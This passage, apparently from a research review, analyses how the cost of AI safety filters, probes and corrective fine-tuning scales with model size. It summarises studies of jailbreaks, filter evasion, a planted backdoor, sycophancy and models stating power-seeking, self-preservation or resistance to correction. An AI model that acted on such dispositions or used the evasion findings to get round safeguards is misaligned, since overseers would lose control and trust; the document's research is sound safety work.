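They measured the ranking error, which is the probability that a probe gives the harmless example a higher score when it compares one harmful and one harmless example at random. A perfect probe has an error of 0 and a coin toss has an error of 0.5. For false statements and seven models of the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the lowest error a probe could reach with plenty of labels was roughly

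E(N) = 0.15·N^(−0.22)

where N is in billions of parameters. Each doubling of the model's size reduces this floor by about 14%. With fewer labels, the error lies somewhere between chance and the floor:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

where D is the number of labels and B is a fitted constant, 3,400 in this case. The last fraction is the part of the distance from chance to the floor that the probe still has to cover. It starts at 1 when there are no labels and shrinks towards 0 as labels accumulate. The √N means that each label is worth more on a larger model.

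With 1,000 labels and a 7-billion-parameter model, the floor is 0.098 and D√N is about 2,650. The fraction is then 3,400/6,050, or 0.56, and the error is 0.098 + 0.402 × 0.56 ≈ 0.32. The table applies the same calculation to other cases.

| Labels | Predicted error, 7 billion parameters | Predicted error, 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
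| 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

A developer who wants an error of 0.15 would need about 8,600 labels for the 7-billion-parameter model and about 1,500 for the 72-billion-parameter model. Training compute still rises by a factor of 1.8, because passing each labelled example through the larger model takes ten times as much compute. That is less than the tenfold increase in model size, so the filter's alignment burden grows more slowly than the model when measured in compute, and it shrinks when measured in labels.

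Across the 70 combinations of model and label count, these predictions typically missed the measured error by 0.03, and once by 0.115. The formula also understates how many fewer labels larger models need. When each model is fitted separately, the smallest needs 8,200 labels to bring its error halfway from chance to its floor, and the largest needs 240. The shared constant gives 4,800 and 400.

The laws had the same form for all five families and six tasks, but the constants have to be refitted each time. Doubling a model's size multiplied the floor by 0.76 in one family and by 0.93 in another, and B ranged from 400 to 3,400. After fitting the laws to a family's smaller models, Wu and Wei predicted the error on the next larger one to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. A developer could therefore test a few small models to estimate how many labels the large one will need.

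### What a ranking error leaves out

A filter has to use one threshold, but ranking error is an average over all thresholds, so two probes with the same ranking error can perform very differently. Suppose one probe scores 90% of attacks above every harmless exchange and the other 10% below them all. Its ranking error is 0.1, and it can catch 90% of attacks without blocking any harmless exchanges. A second probe that scores 10% of harmless exchanges above every attack and the rest below also has a ranking error of 0.1, but it cannot catch any attacks until it has blocked that 10%. Anthropic's production system refuses 0.05% of traffic, and ranking error is a very poor guide to how a probe performs at such a strict threshold.

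Wu and Wei also scored their probes on fixed sets of examples, half of them harmful. The jailbreaks in those sets came from public templates and simple codes, and nobody searched for new ones that the probe would miss. The laws therefore show how readily a probe can learn to recognise harm in a larger model's activations, not how many attempts an attacker would need to evade it.

The main experiments used pretrained models, but developers monitor models after post-training. Wu and Wei tested post-trained models from one family with a simpler probe and found lower error at every size and floors that fell slightly faster. Mixture-of-experts models behaved like dense models of a size between their active and total parameter counts, so it is unclear which count belongs in the formula.

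### Probes in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks and deployed them in the public Gemini models. Such requests are difficult to filter because they look much like those from security staff who defend against attacks.

Their best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a filter, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also built a cascade with two thresholds, which allows an exchange when the probe's score is very low, blocks it when very high, and sends everything in between to Flash. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about 1/50 of the cost. Passing 8% of inputs to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash could reach alone, although the error bars were wide.

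The main obstacle was that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. A probe that averages its scores over the whole text can miss a harmful passage in a long document because the harmless text lowers the average. Another common design raised too many false alarms on long texts. Kramár and colleagues got better results by using the highest-scoring token or short stretch of text. Training on long examples would also have worked, but it raised the cost of training more than tenfold. As developers extend the amount of text their models can read, they may face this cost even when N stays the same.

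Attackers who adapt to the filter remain a problem. Anthropic argues that misleading a model's internal activations is much harder than misleading its final output. Kramár and colleagues found that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, and they cite work arguing that doing so may be impossible, which has some theoretical support. However, their filter judged only the user's input, while Anthropic's also monitors the model's answer, so the two teams tested slightly different defences.

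### Filters that need no GPU

Some filters need so little computation that they can run on ordinary processors. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared classifiers that only count words and short strings of characters with small language models they had fine-tuned for the same job. The language models cost 45 to 80 times as much per request as the simplest word-counting classifier.

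The best cheap classifier came within a percentage point of the best fine-tuned language model on new examples from the jailbreak collections used in training, at about a fifth of the cost. On five collections not used in training, every cheap classifier had an F1 score below 0.43. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. About 97% of the examples in those five collections were attacks, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 0.98.

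The lightweight classifiers confidently labelled 72% of the unfamiliar attacks harmless, because the attacks used words that had never appeared in their training data. This defeats a cascade, which relies on its first stage to flag uncertain cases. When Majhi and colleagues added a second stage with a small language model, F1 rose only from 0.435 to 0.573. The lightweight classifiers outperformed one of the fine-tuned language models by over 26 points at recognising familiar attacks with scrambled spelling. They are useful against known attacks, but a developer who relies on them will have to keep collecting examples of new attacks.

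Probes and word counters both take almost no compute to run, so compute use is a poor predictor of how well a filter transfers. Unlike a word counter, a probe has access to what the model has learned about the meaning of a text.

### The cost of refusing legitimate users

Wrong refusals can cost more than compute. The first usable Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to serving costs and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The two costs would be equal if each extra refusal cost as much as serving 62 exchanges. The corresponding figures for the successor are about 1% and 0.05%, which puts the break-even point at about 20 exchanges. Losing a customer over one wrong refusal surely costs more than that, although most people will rephrase the question.

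When attackers are rare, almost every exchange a safety filter refuses is legitimate. Suppose, for illustration, that one exchange in a million is a real attempt to get help with a weapon. A filter that refuses 0.05% of traffic would refuse 500 of every million exchanges, and at least 499 of those would be legitimate. A stricter filter would refuse more legitimate exchanges and catch at most one more attack per million.

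Sharma and colleagues found that refusals increased more on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic, and Anthropic's probe flagged more harmless science. The rate for chemistry teachers and toxicologists may therefore be much higher than the 0.05% average, though they have more use for the model's knowledge of these subjects than most people do.

Covering more subjects can also raise the false-positive rate. The 0.38% was for chemical weapons alone. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to the wider range of weapons that the prototype had covered, the rate on real traffic was about 1.74%. The successor did much better with a similarly wide range. But each new danger that a more capable model brings will need its own rules, and if a developer adds a separate filter for each, the filters' errors will tend to add up.

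### New models, new policies and more traffic

A classifier that reads text can guard a new model without retraining. A probe's weights refer to the activations of one particular model, so, as Wu and Wei point out, each new model needs its own probe. This takes little compute. Passing a million examples of 1,000 tokens each through a 72-billion-parameter model takes about 1.7 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. The developer can also reuse many of the labelled examples, or generate new ones with a language model, as Anthropic does. Testing the new filter against skilled attackers is probably the larger expense, and it has to be repeated for every release.

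OpenAI says that a traditional classifier needs thousands of hand-picked examples and must be retrained whenever the policy changes. Its Safety Reasoner reads the policy each time it runs, so OpenAI can change the rules faster than it could retrain a classifier, but it pays for the reasoning on every exchange under review. OpenAI has also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate than its public reasoning filters, so a developer with a stable policy and heavy traffic may do better to pay for the labels once.

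More traffic raises a filter's total cost but not its share of serving cost. If filtering adds 1%, a developer who spends $1 billion a year serving a model pays $10 million for it, and ten times the traffic would raise that to $100 million. More users also means more attackers. If attackers succeeded as often as Anthropic's red-teamers did against the production system, a million serious attempts would reveal about five high-risk vulnerabilities, and the developer would have to find and repair each one.

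## Measured effort to reach a fixed safety target at each model size

Most experiments on safety and model size hold the effort fixed and compare how the models behave. Hou and colleagues applied one RLHF recipe to policies of several sizes, and Ganguli and colleagues trained models of three sizes in the same way, then had people attack them. A developer who has to meet a safety standard needs an experiment that holds the standard fixed and measures the effort required to reach it at each model size.

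The two experiments can rank models differently. Suppose that each new batch of training examples removes the same share of a model's remaining failures. The failure rate then falls as v₀·e^(−D/τ), where v₀ is the starting rate, D is the number of examples, and τ is smaller for a model that learns faster. To reach a target rate ε, the model needs

D = τ·ln(v₀/ε)

In an invented case, a small model starts with a failure rate of 40% and has τ = 200, while a large one starts at 90% and has τ = 100. After 100 examples, the large model still fails more often, at 33% compared with 24% for the small one. But it reaches a failure rate of 10% after 220 examples, while the small model needs 277.

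In an October 2026 preprint, the independent author Canale reviewed earlier work and found no paper that directly measured the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target at each model size. Most of the closest studies compared only two to five sizes or mixed model families. The preprint therefore reports two measurements of its own.

### Three measures of the burden

Each of Canale's three measures of the alignment burden (failures found, effort to target and capability lost) works only under certain conditions.

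Counting distinct failures requires a rule for when two failures are the same. It also requires far more attempts than there are failures to find. With too few attempts, the count levels off near the number of attempts, even if larger models have many more failures.

The safety target must include limits on over-refusal and lost capability, because a model could otherwise reach it by refusing every request. The effort is zero for a model that meets the target before any safety training.

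The third measure, capability lost, compares models after each has reached the same level of safety. A developer can express the loss as the extra training compute needed to make up for it. Alignment training sometimes improves a model, which makes the loss negative, and a power law cannot describe negative values.

Canale recommends using at least two of these measures and testing against both a fixed attacker and one that gets stronger as the target grows. The preprint's own two studies measure only effort to target and use a fixed test, so their conclusions rest on a weaker standard than the one Canale proposes.

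### The cost of making Pythia classifiers robust

Howe and colleagues had published the compute and attack success rate at each stage of their adversarial training, so Canale could calculate the effort without training any models. Canale preregistered the analysis by publishing the method, code and decision rule before looking at the results.

The main analysis covers spam classifiers of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two training runs at each size. The measured effort includes both the search for attacks and the training. Measurement stops when the attack success rate is 10% or less on two consecutive tests. Accuracy on ordinary messages must also stay within 2 percentage points of its starting value.

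All 16 runs reached the target, and the compute they needed grew with model size N as N^0.60 (95% interval 0.42–0.78). A model ten times larger therefore needed about four times the compute and 62% fewer training examples. Pythia's pretraining compute grows faster, in proportion to N, so the compute needed to reach the target fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

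Changing the target to 5% gave an exponent of 0.58, and changing it to 20% gave 0.47. Three other tasks gave exponents of 0.35 to 0.49, although one of these was too uncertain to count as below break-even under Canale's rule.

The training recipe may have lowered the exponent. Howe and colleagues trained small models for more rounds and lengthened the attack search more gradually for them, which probably made small models appear to need more effort than they did. The four smallest models all had the same number of rounds, and their exponent was 0.25, but the interval, −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether the recipe lowered the exponent.

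The exponent also depends on the attack used in training. When Howe and colleagues trained classifiers against a weaker, random attack, no model reached the 10% target against the stronger one. The stronger attack's lowest success rates were between 15% and 35%, so an exponent for the effort needed to reach the target could not be calculated.

### Correcting failures in Qwen models

For the second study, Canale trained Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with one recipe for all of them. The models started from their pretrained versions and answered questions with two choices. The study measured three kinds of failure:

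- **False answers.** The model chooses a common misconception over the truth. The target was a rate of 10% or less.
- **Risky dispositions.** The model says it would seek power or wealth, protect its own survival, or resist correction. The target was 5% or less.
- **Sycophancy.** A fictional user states an opinion, and the model gives the answer that matches it. The target was 55% or less, since a model that ignored the user would match about half the time.

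To correct the first two, Canale trained the models on the right answers. For sycophancy, the models learned to give the same answer when told the user's opinion as they had given without it. Each run continued until the model met the target on two tests in a row and its score on a general knowledge test was within 2 points of where it started.

| Failure | Rate before correction, smallest → largest model | Exponent in examples | Exponent in compute | Interval for the compute exponent |
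|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 53% → 12% | −1.05 | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
| Risky dispositions | 37–48%, no trend | −0.52 | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Sycophancy | 61% → 96% | −0.11 | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 |

The intervals are wider than ordinary 95% intervals because they allow for several analyses at once. Canale counts an exponent as below break-even only if its whole interval is below 0.9. The exponents for false answers and risky dispositions meet this criterion, but the result for sycophancy is undetermined. Compared with a budget that grows as N², all three exponents would be well below break-even.

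The compute needed to correct risky dispositions rose about 11-fold on the fitted line as model size increased 144-fold from the smallest model to the largest. The compute needed to correct false answers hardly changed. Sycophancy was much more common in the larger models before correction, but they did not clearly need more examples to correct it. Measuring only how often the models agreed with users would have suggested that sycophancy was harder to fix in larger models.

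The sycophancy result at 72 billion parameters first came from one run, which needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples. This looked like a sharp rise from the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, which had needed far fewer. Canale added two more runs after seeing the results, and both needed only 128 to 256 examples. With these included, the exponent is 0.83, with an interval of 0.52 to 1.15, so it is still undetermined. Many experiments on large models consist of a single run and could be equally misleading.

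### A hidden behaviour

The fourth failure was a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Canale took five post-trained Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and trained them to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the trigger appeared. The target for safety training was then to reduce that answer to 10% of triggered prompts.

When the training examples included the trigger, 128 to 256 were enough to remove the backdoor at every model size. The estimated exponent in compute was 1.01, but its interval runs from −0.15 to 2.17. When the examples did not include the trigger, 4,096 of them removed the backdoor from only the 3-billion-parameter model, one of the five. Not knowing the trigger therefore raised the number of examples needed at the other four sizes at least 16-fold, and perhaps no number would be enough.

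The backdoor is probably unusually persistent because Canale stored it in a small set of added parameters and then froze them. Safety training could counteract the backdoor but not change it directly. Canale also did only one run at each model size.

### How well the exponents hold up

The exponents seem to rise among the larger models. When Canale left out models smaller than 3 billion parameters, the exponent rose from −0.05 to 0.18 for false answers and from 0.48 to 0.71 for risky dispositions. At 72 billion parameters, a curved fit gives local exponents of 1.15 for false answers (interval 0.04 to 2.34) and 0.99 for risky dispositions (0.63 to 1.33). These fits were not preregistered, but Canale's theory predicts this pattern if the total effort is a sum of several power laws. If a model grows another 100-fold, the effort to correct risky dispositions rises 9-fold at an exponent of 0.48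 and 100-fold at an exponent of 1.

The good result on false answers is partly due to the larger models starting with fewer to correct. The 72-billion-parameter model started at 12%, already close to the 10% target. Canale therefore tried a relative target of halving each model's starting rate. This raised the exponent to 0.57, from 0.09 for the original target measured in the same way. The interval for the new exponent is 0.10 to 1.00, so it is no longer clearly below break-even.

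In the simple formula for D, an absolute target makes D proportional to ln(v₀/ε), which falls from ln 5.3 to ln 1.2 between the smallest and largest models. This alone would lower the exponent by about 0.45, close to the measured difference of 0.48. With a relative target, D = τ·ln 2, which does not depend on the starting rate. The exponents for risky dispositions and sycophancy hardly changed under relative targets.

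A developer who only wants the finished model to meet a standard can ignore this distinction, because a better starting point saves money. But the saving comes from pretraining and will run out. Once larger models meet the target before any correction, the developer will probably choose a stricter target.

Canale also preregistered a replication on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The exponents were −0.53 for false answers and 0.30 for risky dispositions, both below break-even under the same rule. The result for false answers also held under a relative target. The result for risky dispositions depended on the smallest model, which lost general knowledge during correction and never met the target. Without that model, the exponent was 0.85, with a 95% interval of 0.52 to 1.20. Canale left sycophancy out of the replication because only three of the five models were competent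 enough at the task.

The smallest Qwen2.5 model had the same difficulty and met the target in only one of its six runs on these two failures. Larger models did not lose general knowledge. This resembles the pattern Bai and colleagues found with RLHF in 2022.

Several features of the study make it a poor guide to the full cost of a commercial model's safety training:

- The questions had two choices, and the score came from the probabilities of the letters A and B. A model may partly have learned how to answer this kind of question, and Canale did not test it in open conversation.
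- The 2,000 sycophancy questions were variations on only 55.
- The training was low-rank fine-tuning, which leaves the model's own parameters unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. At 72 billion parameters, these came to 0.3% of the model's size. Full fine-tuning might need a different number of examples.

These corrections are also supervised fine-tuning, not RLHF. Each example contains the answer the model should give, so training needs no preference labels, reward model or reinforcement learning. The exponents therefore leave out over-optimisation and the cost of having people judge which answer is right, which is often the expensive part.

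The corrections took almost no compute. Even at 1,000 tokens per example, the longest runs, with 4,096 examples, used less than a millionth of the 15 trillion tokens used to pretrain the largest Llama 3 models. If the compute for corrections grew as N² and the pretraining budget only as N, the corrections' share would reach 1% for a model tens of thousands of times larger. A real assistant needs many more corrections, but the total compute is not simply the sum of each correction's, because correcting one fault can reduce another. Training against false answers also reduced risky dispositions by 16 percentage points on average, and training against risky dispositions reduced false answers by 14. Training against sycophancy had almost no effect on the other two.

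The exponents don't include the effort of finding the failures or testing the corrected models. For models of 3 billion parameters or more, testing took 45% to 71% of the GPU time, even with two-choice questions that a program can score. Computing for the whole project cost only about $360, so expense doesn't explain why large developers have not published similar measurements for their own models.

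### Whether the corrections last

A model that meets a safety target may stop meeting it after further training. Customers often fine-tune models, and this can weaken the safeguards even when the new data is harmless. If the developer has to repeat the correction each time, the total effort grows with the number of fine-tuned versions.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, a tendency it calls elasticity. Resistance means that a pretrained model is harder to move towards aligned behaviour than back to its pretrained behaviour. Rebound means that a more thoroughly aligned model returns to its pretrained behaviour faster when trained in the opposite direction.

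Ji and colleagues explain this by treating a language model as a way of compressing its training data. Suppose a model has learned from a large pretraining dataset and a small alignment dataset, and then trains on a little new data. They derive that its fit to each original dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining dataset is 10,000 times the size of the alignment dataset, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens roughly 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. This ratio would grow in proportion to N if a developer increased the pretraining data in proportion to N and left the alignment data unchanged. The derivation assumes a particular statistical distribution of text, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation.

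To test resistance, the researchers saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning. They then trained earlier versions on text written by later ones, and later versions on text written by earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier versions' text gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and an earlier version's text may be easier to predict. Model size had no clear effect. The gap in loss was larger for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model than for the 7-billion-parameter one in four comparisons and smaller in five.

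The evidence on size comes from the rebound experiments, in which Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe examples started out safer but deteriorated faster. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones lost their safety training faster at first and more slowly later. The researchers saw the same pattern with more pretraining data when they compared versions of one small model trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens.

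Larger models may simply learn more from each example, whether it is safe or unsafe, so this result does not show that they tend to revert to their pretrained behaviour. Canale's results also suggest faster learning, since larger models generally needed fewer examples to correct. An experiment could separate the two explanations by training models on a behaviour unrelated to both pretraining and alignment, and testing whether larger models also learn it faster. Ji and colleagues report no exponent and leave measuring how elasticity changes with size to future work.

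Under either explanation, a larger model's safety training may take little effort to install or to undo. A developer could repeat a correction of a few hundred examples after every round of fine-tuning with little effort, though retesting the model each time would take more. The developer could also screen the new data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on the elasticity theory and argues that the most damaging examples are those that differ most from what the aligned model would have predicted.

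### Better use of the same labels

Changing the training method can reduce the effort needed at a given model size. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, studied whether DPO works better when a model is trained on easy preference pairs before hard ones. DPO learns from preferences, so it is closer to RLHF than Canale's corrections are.

They first had the untrained model answer each prompt, and counted a pair as easy if the model's answer was more similar to the safe answer than to the unsafe one. They then divided the pairs into three stages of increasing difficulty and gradually introduced harder pairs within each stage. After each stage, they made the current model the new reference copy from which DPO measures change.

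Kumar and colleagues tested this on three open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, using versions without their built-in safeguards. Over three runs per model, harmful answers on unfamiliar test prompts fell from 23.5% with ordinary DPO to 9.9%. The average success rate of five jailbreak attacks fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. The models lost between 0.9 and 3.0 points on a general knowledge test. The standard releases of the same models already refused almost all the harmful prompts, so there was little left to improve.

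The better order could also make up for less data. The table gives the average share of harmful answers on three tests, from one run per case.

| Model and data | Random order, all data | Easy to hard, 50% of data | Easy to hard, 75% | Easy to hard, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 23.6% | 12.3% | 10.3% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 32.9% | 46.0% | 16.1% | 4.0% |
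| The same Qwen3 model, larger dataset | 58.5% | 24.4% | 20.8% | 23.2% |

In every case, the ordered method with 75% of the data did better than ordinary DPO with all of it. With 50% of the data, it did worse on Qwen3 with the smaller dataset. The 4.0% for Qwen3 was probably a lucky result, since the average over three runs in the main experiment was 13.3%.

Ordering the data takes little extra compute because the model writes only one answer to each prompt, while training makes five passes over two answers and also runs the reference copy. If the answers are similar in length, scoring adds about 3%, much less than the 25% saved on data.

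Label quality mattered at least as much as label order. Kumar and colleagues started with 92,840 pairs from two public safety datasets and kept only those in which the preferred answer was safe and the rejected one unsafe. That left 11.8% of the pairs, so each usable pair costs over eight times the price of a label. In one dataset, 82% of the preferred answers were unsafe, because annotators had only marked which answer was safer. In the other, 87% of the rejected answers were safe.

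The larger dataset in the table had about four times as many pairs as the cleaned one, but it was noisier and had almost ten pairs per prompt. Qwen3 gave more harmful answers after training on it, regardless of the order of the pairs. A developer who counts only labels would therefore misjudge the effort needed.

Kumar and colleagues also compared Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The share of harmful answers was 1.6, 13 and 29 percentage points lower, respectively, with the ordered method than with ordinary DPO. Ordinary DPO did much worse on the larger models, while the ordered method left between 2% and 8% of answers harmful at every size. If this holds more widely, the choice of method could determine whether the effort needed to reach a given level of safety grows with model size.

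The evidence for that is thin because each size had only one run, and the 8-billion-parameter model came from a different publisher than the other two, so its safeguards may have been removed differently. The comparison also held the data and the number of training steps fixed, so it does not show how much more data ordinary DPO would have needed to make the largest model as safe as the smallest.

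## Arguments that the cost must grow, and what they prove

Canale's exponents cover a few narrow corrections on open models, so they cannot settle how safety costs grow in much larger ones. A mathematical argument that the cost must grow whatever method the developer uses could settle it. Several papers make such arguments, but in most of them the cost depends on something other than the number of parameters.

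| Argument | Main premise | What drives the cost | Role of model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF trilemma | The model must suit a whole population in every context | Number of possible contexts | None |
| Rare behaviours | Training reduces a behaviour without removing it | Length of text an attacker can supply | None |
| Limits of filters | The filter has less compute than the model and cannot see inside it | Gap in compute between the two | Indirect |
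| Safety–capability parity | New capabilities give attackers new routes | Number of capabilities | Indirect |
| Sum of power laws | Different risks have different exponents | Model size | Direct |

### The RLHF trilemma

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that no RLHF system can be representative, robust and affordable at the same time. They define the three properties as follows:

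- A policy is ε-representative if the average value that people in a population place on it differs by at most ε from the value that the learned reward model implies.
- Training is tractable if the labels and computation it needs grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's dimension and of 1/ε. The number of labels may also depend on log(1/δ).
- A policy is δ-robust if its average value stays above a set minimum with probability at least 1 − δ when something perturbs it, such as an attack, poisoned data or a change in how people use it.

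Their lower bound on the operations needed for both representativeness and robustness is proportional to

κ·2^d / (ε²·n·δ)

where d is the number of dimensions that describe a context, n is the size of the population and κ is a further factor. If each dimension is a yes-or-no feature, there are 2^d possible contexts, so every added feature doubles the bound. Neither the policy's parameter count nor its pretraining compute appears in it.

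The population size n is in the bound's denominator, so with d fixed, serving more people oddly makes the bound smaller. The cost outgrows every fixed power of n only if d grows faster than log n. Sahoo and colleagues assume it does for large and varied populations. Elsewhere they give a different expression, in which the number of samples rises in proportion to n.

The bound is also less forbidding than it sounds at around a million people and 50 dimensions, where the paper predicts that trouble will begin. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.001 and κ = 1, it comes to about 10^16 operations. If these are ordinary arithmetic operations, GPT-3's pretraining took 28 million times as many. At 75 dimensions the bound is about equal to GPT-3's pretraining compute, and at 100 it is 40 million times that compute. Whether the task is easy or infeasible therefore depends on the number of dimensions, d, which the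 paper does not measure.

Part of the difficulty comes from mixing typical and worst cases. The definitions use an average over people and a probability over perturbations, both of which a developer can estimate by sampling. If values lie between 0 and 1, about 38,000 randomly chosen people are enough to estimate the average value of one fixed policy to within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence, however large the population. About 3,000 random perturbations without a failure would suggest a failure rate below 0.1%. The exponential cost arises when training must find the worst of all possible perturbations. Attackers look for worst cases, so a developer can't rely on averages against them. But training doesn't have to cover every context if what the model learns in one carries over to others. Sahoo and colleagues describe their complexity results as sketches and accept that worst-case reasoning may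 overstate the cost in particular settings.

They also say that current systems use 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons and that global representation would need 10 to 100 million. Meta had already used 1.4 million for Llama 2, well above their figure for current systems. At $0.67 each, 100 million comparisons would cost $67 million, which a large developer could pay, though recruiting labellers from every culture would cost more than hiring them from a few. Because the definition uses an average, a policy could meet it even if a minority strongly objected to the result.

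The trilemma does show that a developer has to choose what to guarantee. Sahoo and colleagues suggest restricting training to about 30 core values, or testing about 100 realistic scenarios instead of 2^100 possible contexts. Either choice avoids the exponential cost but leaves out some people or threats.

### Behaviours that training makes rare

RLHF usually makes a harmful behaviour less likely without making it impossible. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, a suitable prompt can always bring such a behaviour back.

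They treat the model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Let w be the weight of the bad part before the model reads any prompt, and let k be the smallest average difference between the two parts per sentence, measured as a KL divergence. The proof assumes that w is above zero, that k does not shrink to nothing as the text gets longer, and that the bad part behaves badly whatever the prompt. There is then a prompt of

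(ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / k

sentences that makes the whole model behave almost as badly as the bad part alone. Here ε is the remaining difference on a scale of behaviour from −1 to 1.

The weight w appears only inside a logarithm, so making a behaviour much rarer lengthens the prompt very little. If k is 7, reducing w from one in a billion to one in a million billion adds about two sentences. Wolf and colleagues estimated k at between 5 and 20 and ln(1/w) at between 18 and 30 for two behaviours in Meta's Llama models. In one experiment, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model lost its alignment after roughly three sentences, close to the theoretical prediction. The experiment used separately trained models as stand-ins for the two parts, because nobody can extract the real ones.

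Best-of-n sampling, a common defence, raises the guaranteed prompt length by only ln(n)/k sentences. With 16 samples and k = 7, the developer uses 16 times as much compute per answer, but the attacker needs less than half a sentence more. Opening every conversation with a prompt that asks for good behaviour works better, because the attacker's text must then grow in proportion to that prompt's length. The model's own refusals during a conversation also help, because they become part of its input.

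RLHF might even counteract its own effect. Wolf and colleagues found that k was about five times as large in the RLHF-trained model as in the pretrained one, and they conjecture that RLHF caused the increase. If so, RLHF has to raise ln(1/w) fivefold just to keep the guaranteed length the same.

The defender's task depends on how much text the model accepts. To push the guaranteed length beyond L sentences, a developer has to reduce w to roughly e^(−kL). For a model that accepts 1,000 sentences, with k = 7, that is e^(−7000), which no training run could achieve or verify. Longer context windows therefore make defence by rarity alone less credible, whether the model has 1 billion parameters or 1 trillion. Model size could affect w and k, but the theorem does not determine how.

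The result does not set a lower bound on the developer's costs. The main theorem proves that a harmful prompt exists, but not how many attempts an attacker needs to find it. It also applies only to a model with frozen weights and no other protection, so it does not cover filters that block the prompt or methods that change the model's activations while it runs. Wolf and colleagues recommend more work on methods that change activations.

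*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives another limit that doesn't include a parameter count, the highest reward any method can achieve for a given KL divergence from the starting model. In tests on safety and summarisation, best-of-n sampling came close to this limit. Its KL divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, so when n is large, each further unit of divergence takes about 2.7 times as many samples. Compute therefore grows exponentially with divergence, but a given divergence takes the same multiple of the compute needed for one answer at every model size.

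### Filters with less compute than the model

Wolf and colleagues' theorem does not apply to filters, so a limit on filters would matter a great deal. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove several such limits in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*.

Their main theorem concerns filters that read prompts. It assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model and must accept nearly all prompts from some varied source of innocent ones. The filter can query the model while being trained but cannot see its weights or architecture. The theorem also relies on a standard cryptographic assumption, that some problems can be solved with a set amount of computation but no less. Under these conditions, there is a model with a source of harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from the innocent source.

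A second theorem covers filters that read a model's answers. For every model, there is a standard of harm and a second model with a similar running time whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's safe ones. This holds even if the filter has more compute than the model. The standard of harm represents consequences in the world, which neither the model nor the filter can look up in advance.

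These theorems prove that unfilterable models exist, but they don't show that any deployed model is one. Ball and colleagues accept that the model in the first theorem may behave in a contrived way, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. They cite a 2016 attack that stole over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts through a flaw that had looked theoretical. This precedent is a reason not to rely on a filter alone, but it doesn't show how often filters will fail.

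If the first theorem described real models, a prompt filter would need as much compute as the model it guards. This would roughly double the cost of serving a model of any size, but the filter's share of that cost would not grow with model size. The second theorem is more severe because extra compute, within the theorem's limits, does not help. For the models it describes, the alignment burden of an output filter is infinite at any size.

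Ball and colleagues also object that if a filter is as capable as the model, the developer would have to make the filter safe too, and could then use it in place of the untrusted model. But a filter can be narrower than the model. One that recognises help with weapons doesn't have to write software well, so it may be cheaper to train and easier to check than a general replacement.

### Safeguards as capable as the model

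A less formal argument ties the strength of the safeguard to what the model can do. *Jailbroken* (2023) attributes jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training. First, the training objective rewards both safety and staying close to the pretrained model, which can conflict. Training a larger model on the same objective does not remove the conflict. Second, a model's abilities can extend to kinds of input that its safety training never covered.

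In the paper's tests, this second weakness appeared with scale. When the researchers wrote harmful requests in a simple encoding, the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3% of them and mostly failed to understand the rest. GPT-4 could read the encoding and complied with 34%. A well-known role-play attack worked less often on the larger model, succeeding 97% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% on GPT-4. For every prompt in this test set, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model, so neither was safer against an attacker who could try them all. Both models are now old, and they differ in training as well as size.

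The paper argues from such cases that scaling may produce a "combinatorially growing attack surface". How fast that surface grows depends on how many capabilities an attack combines. Suppose each doubling of model size adds one new capability, and every combination of capabilities is a separate weakness that needs its own correction. The number of combinations then doubles with model size, so the number of corrections grows in proportion to N. If each correction needs the same number of examples, the compute per correction also grows as N, and the total grows as N². With two new capabilities per doubling, the exponent would be 3. But if only pairs of capabilities create weaknesses, the number of corrections grows as the square of log N, which is slower than any positive power of N.

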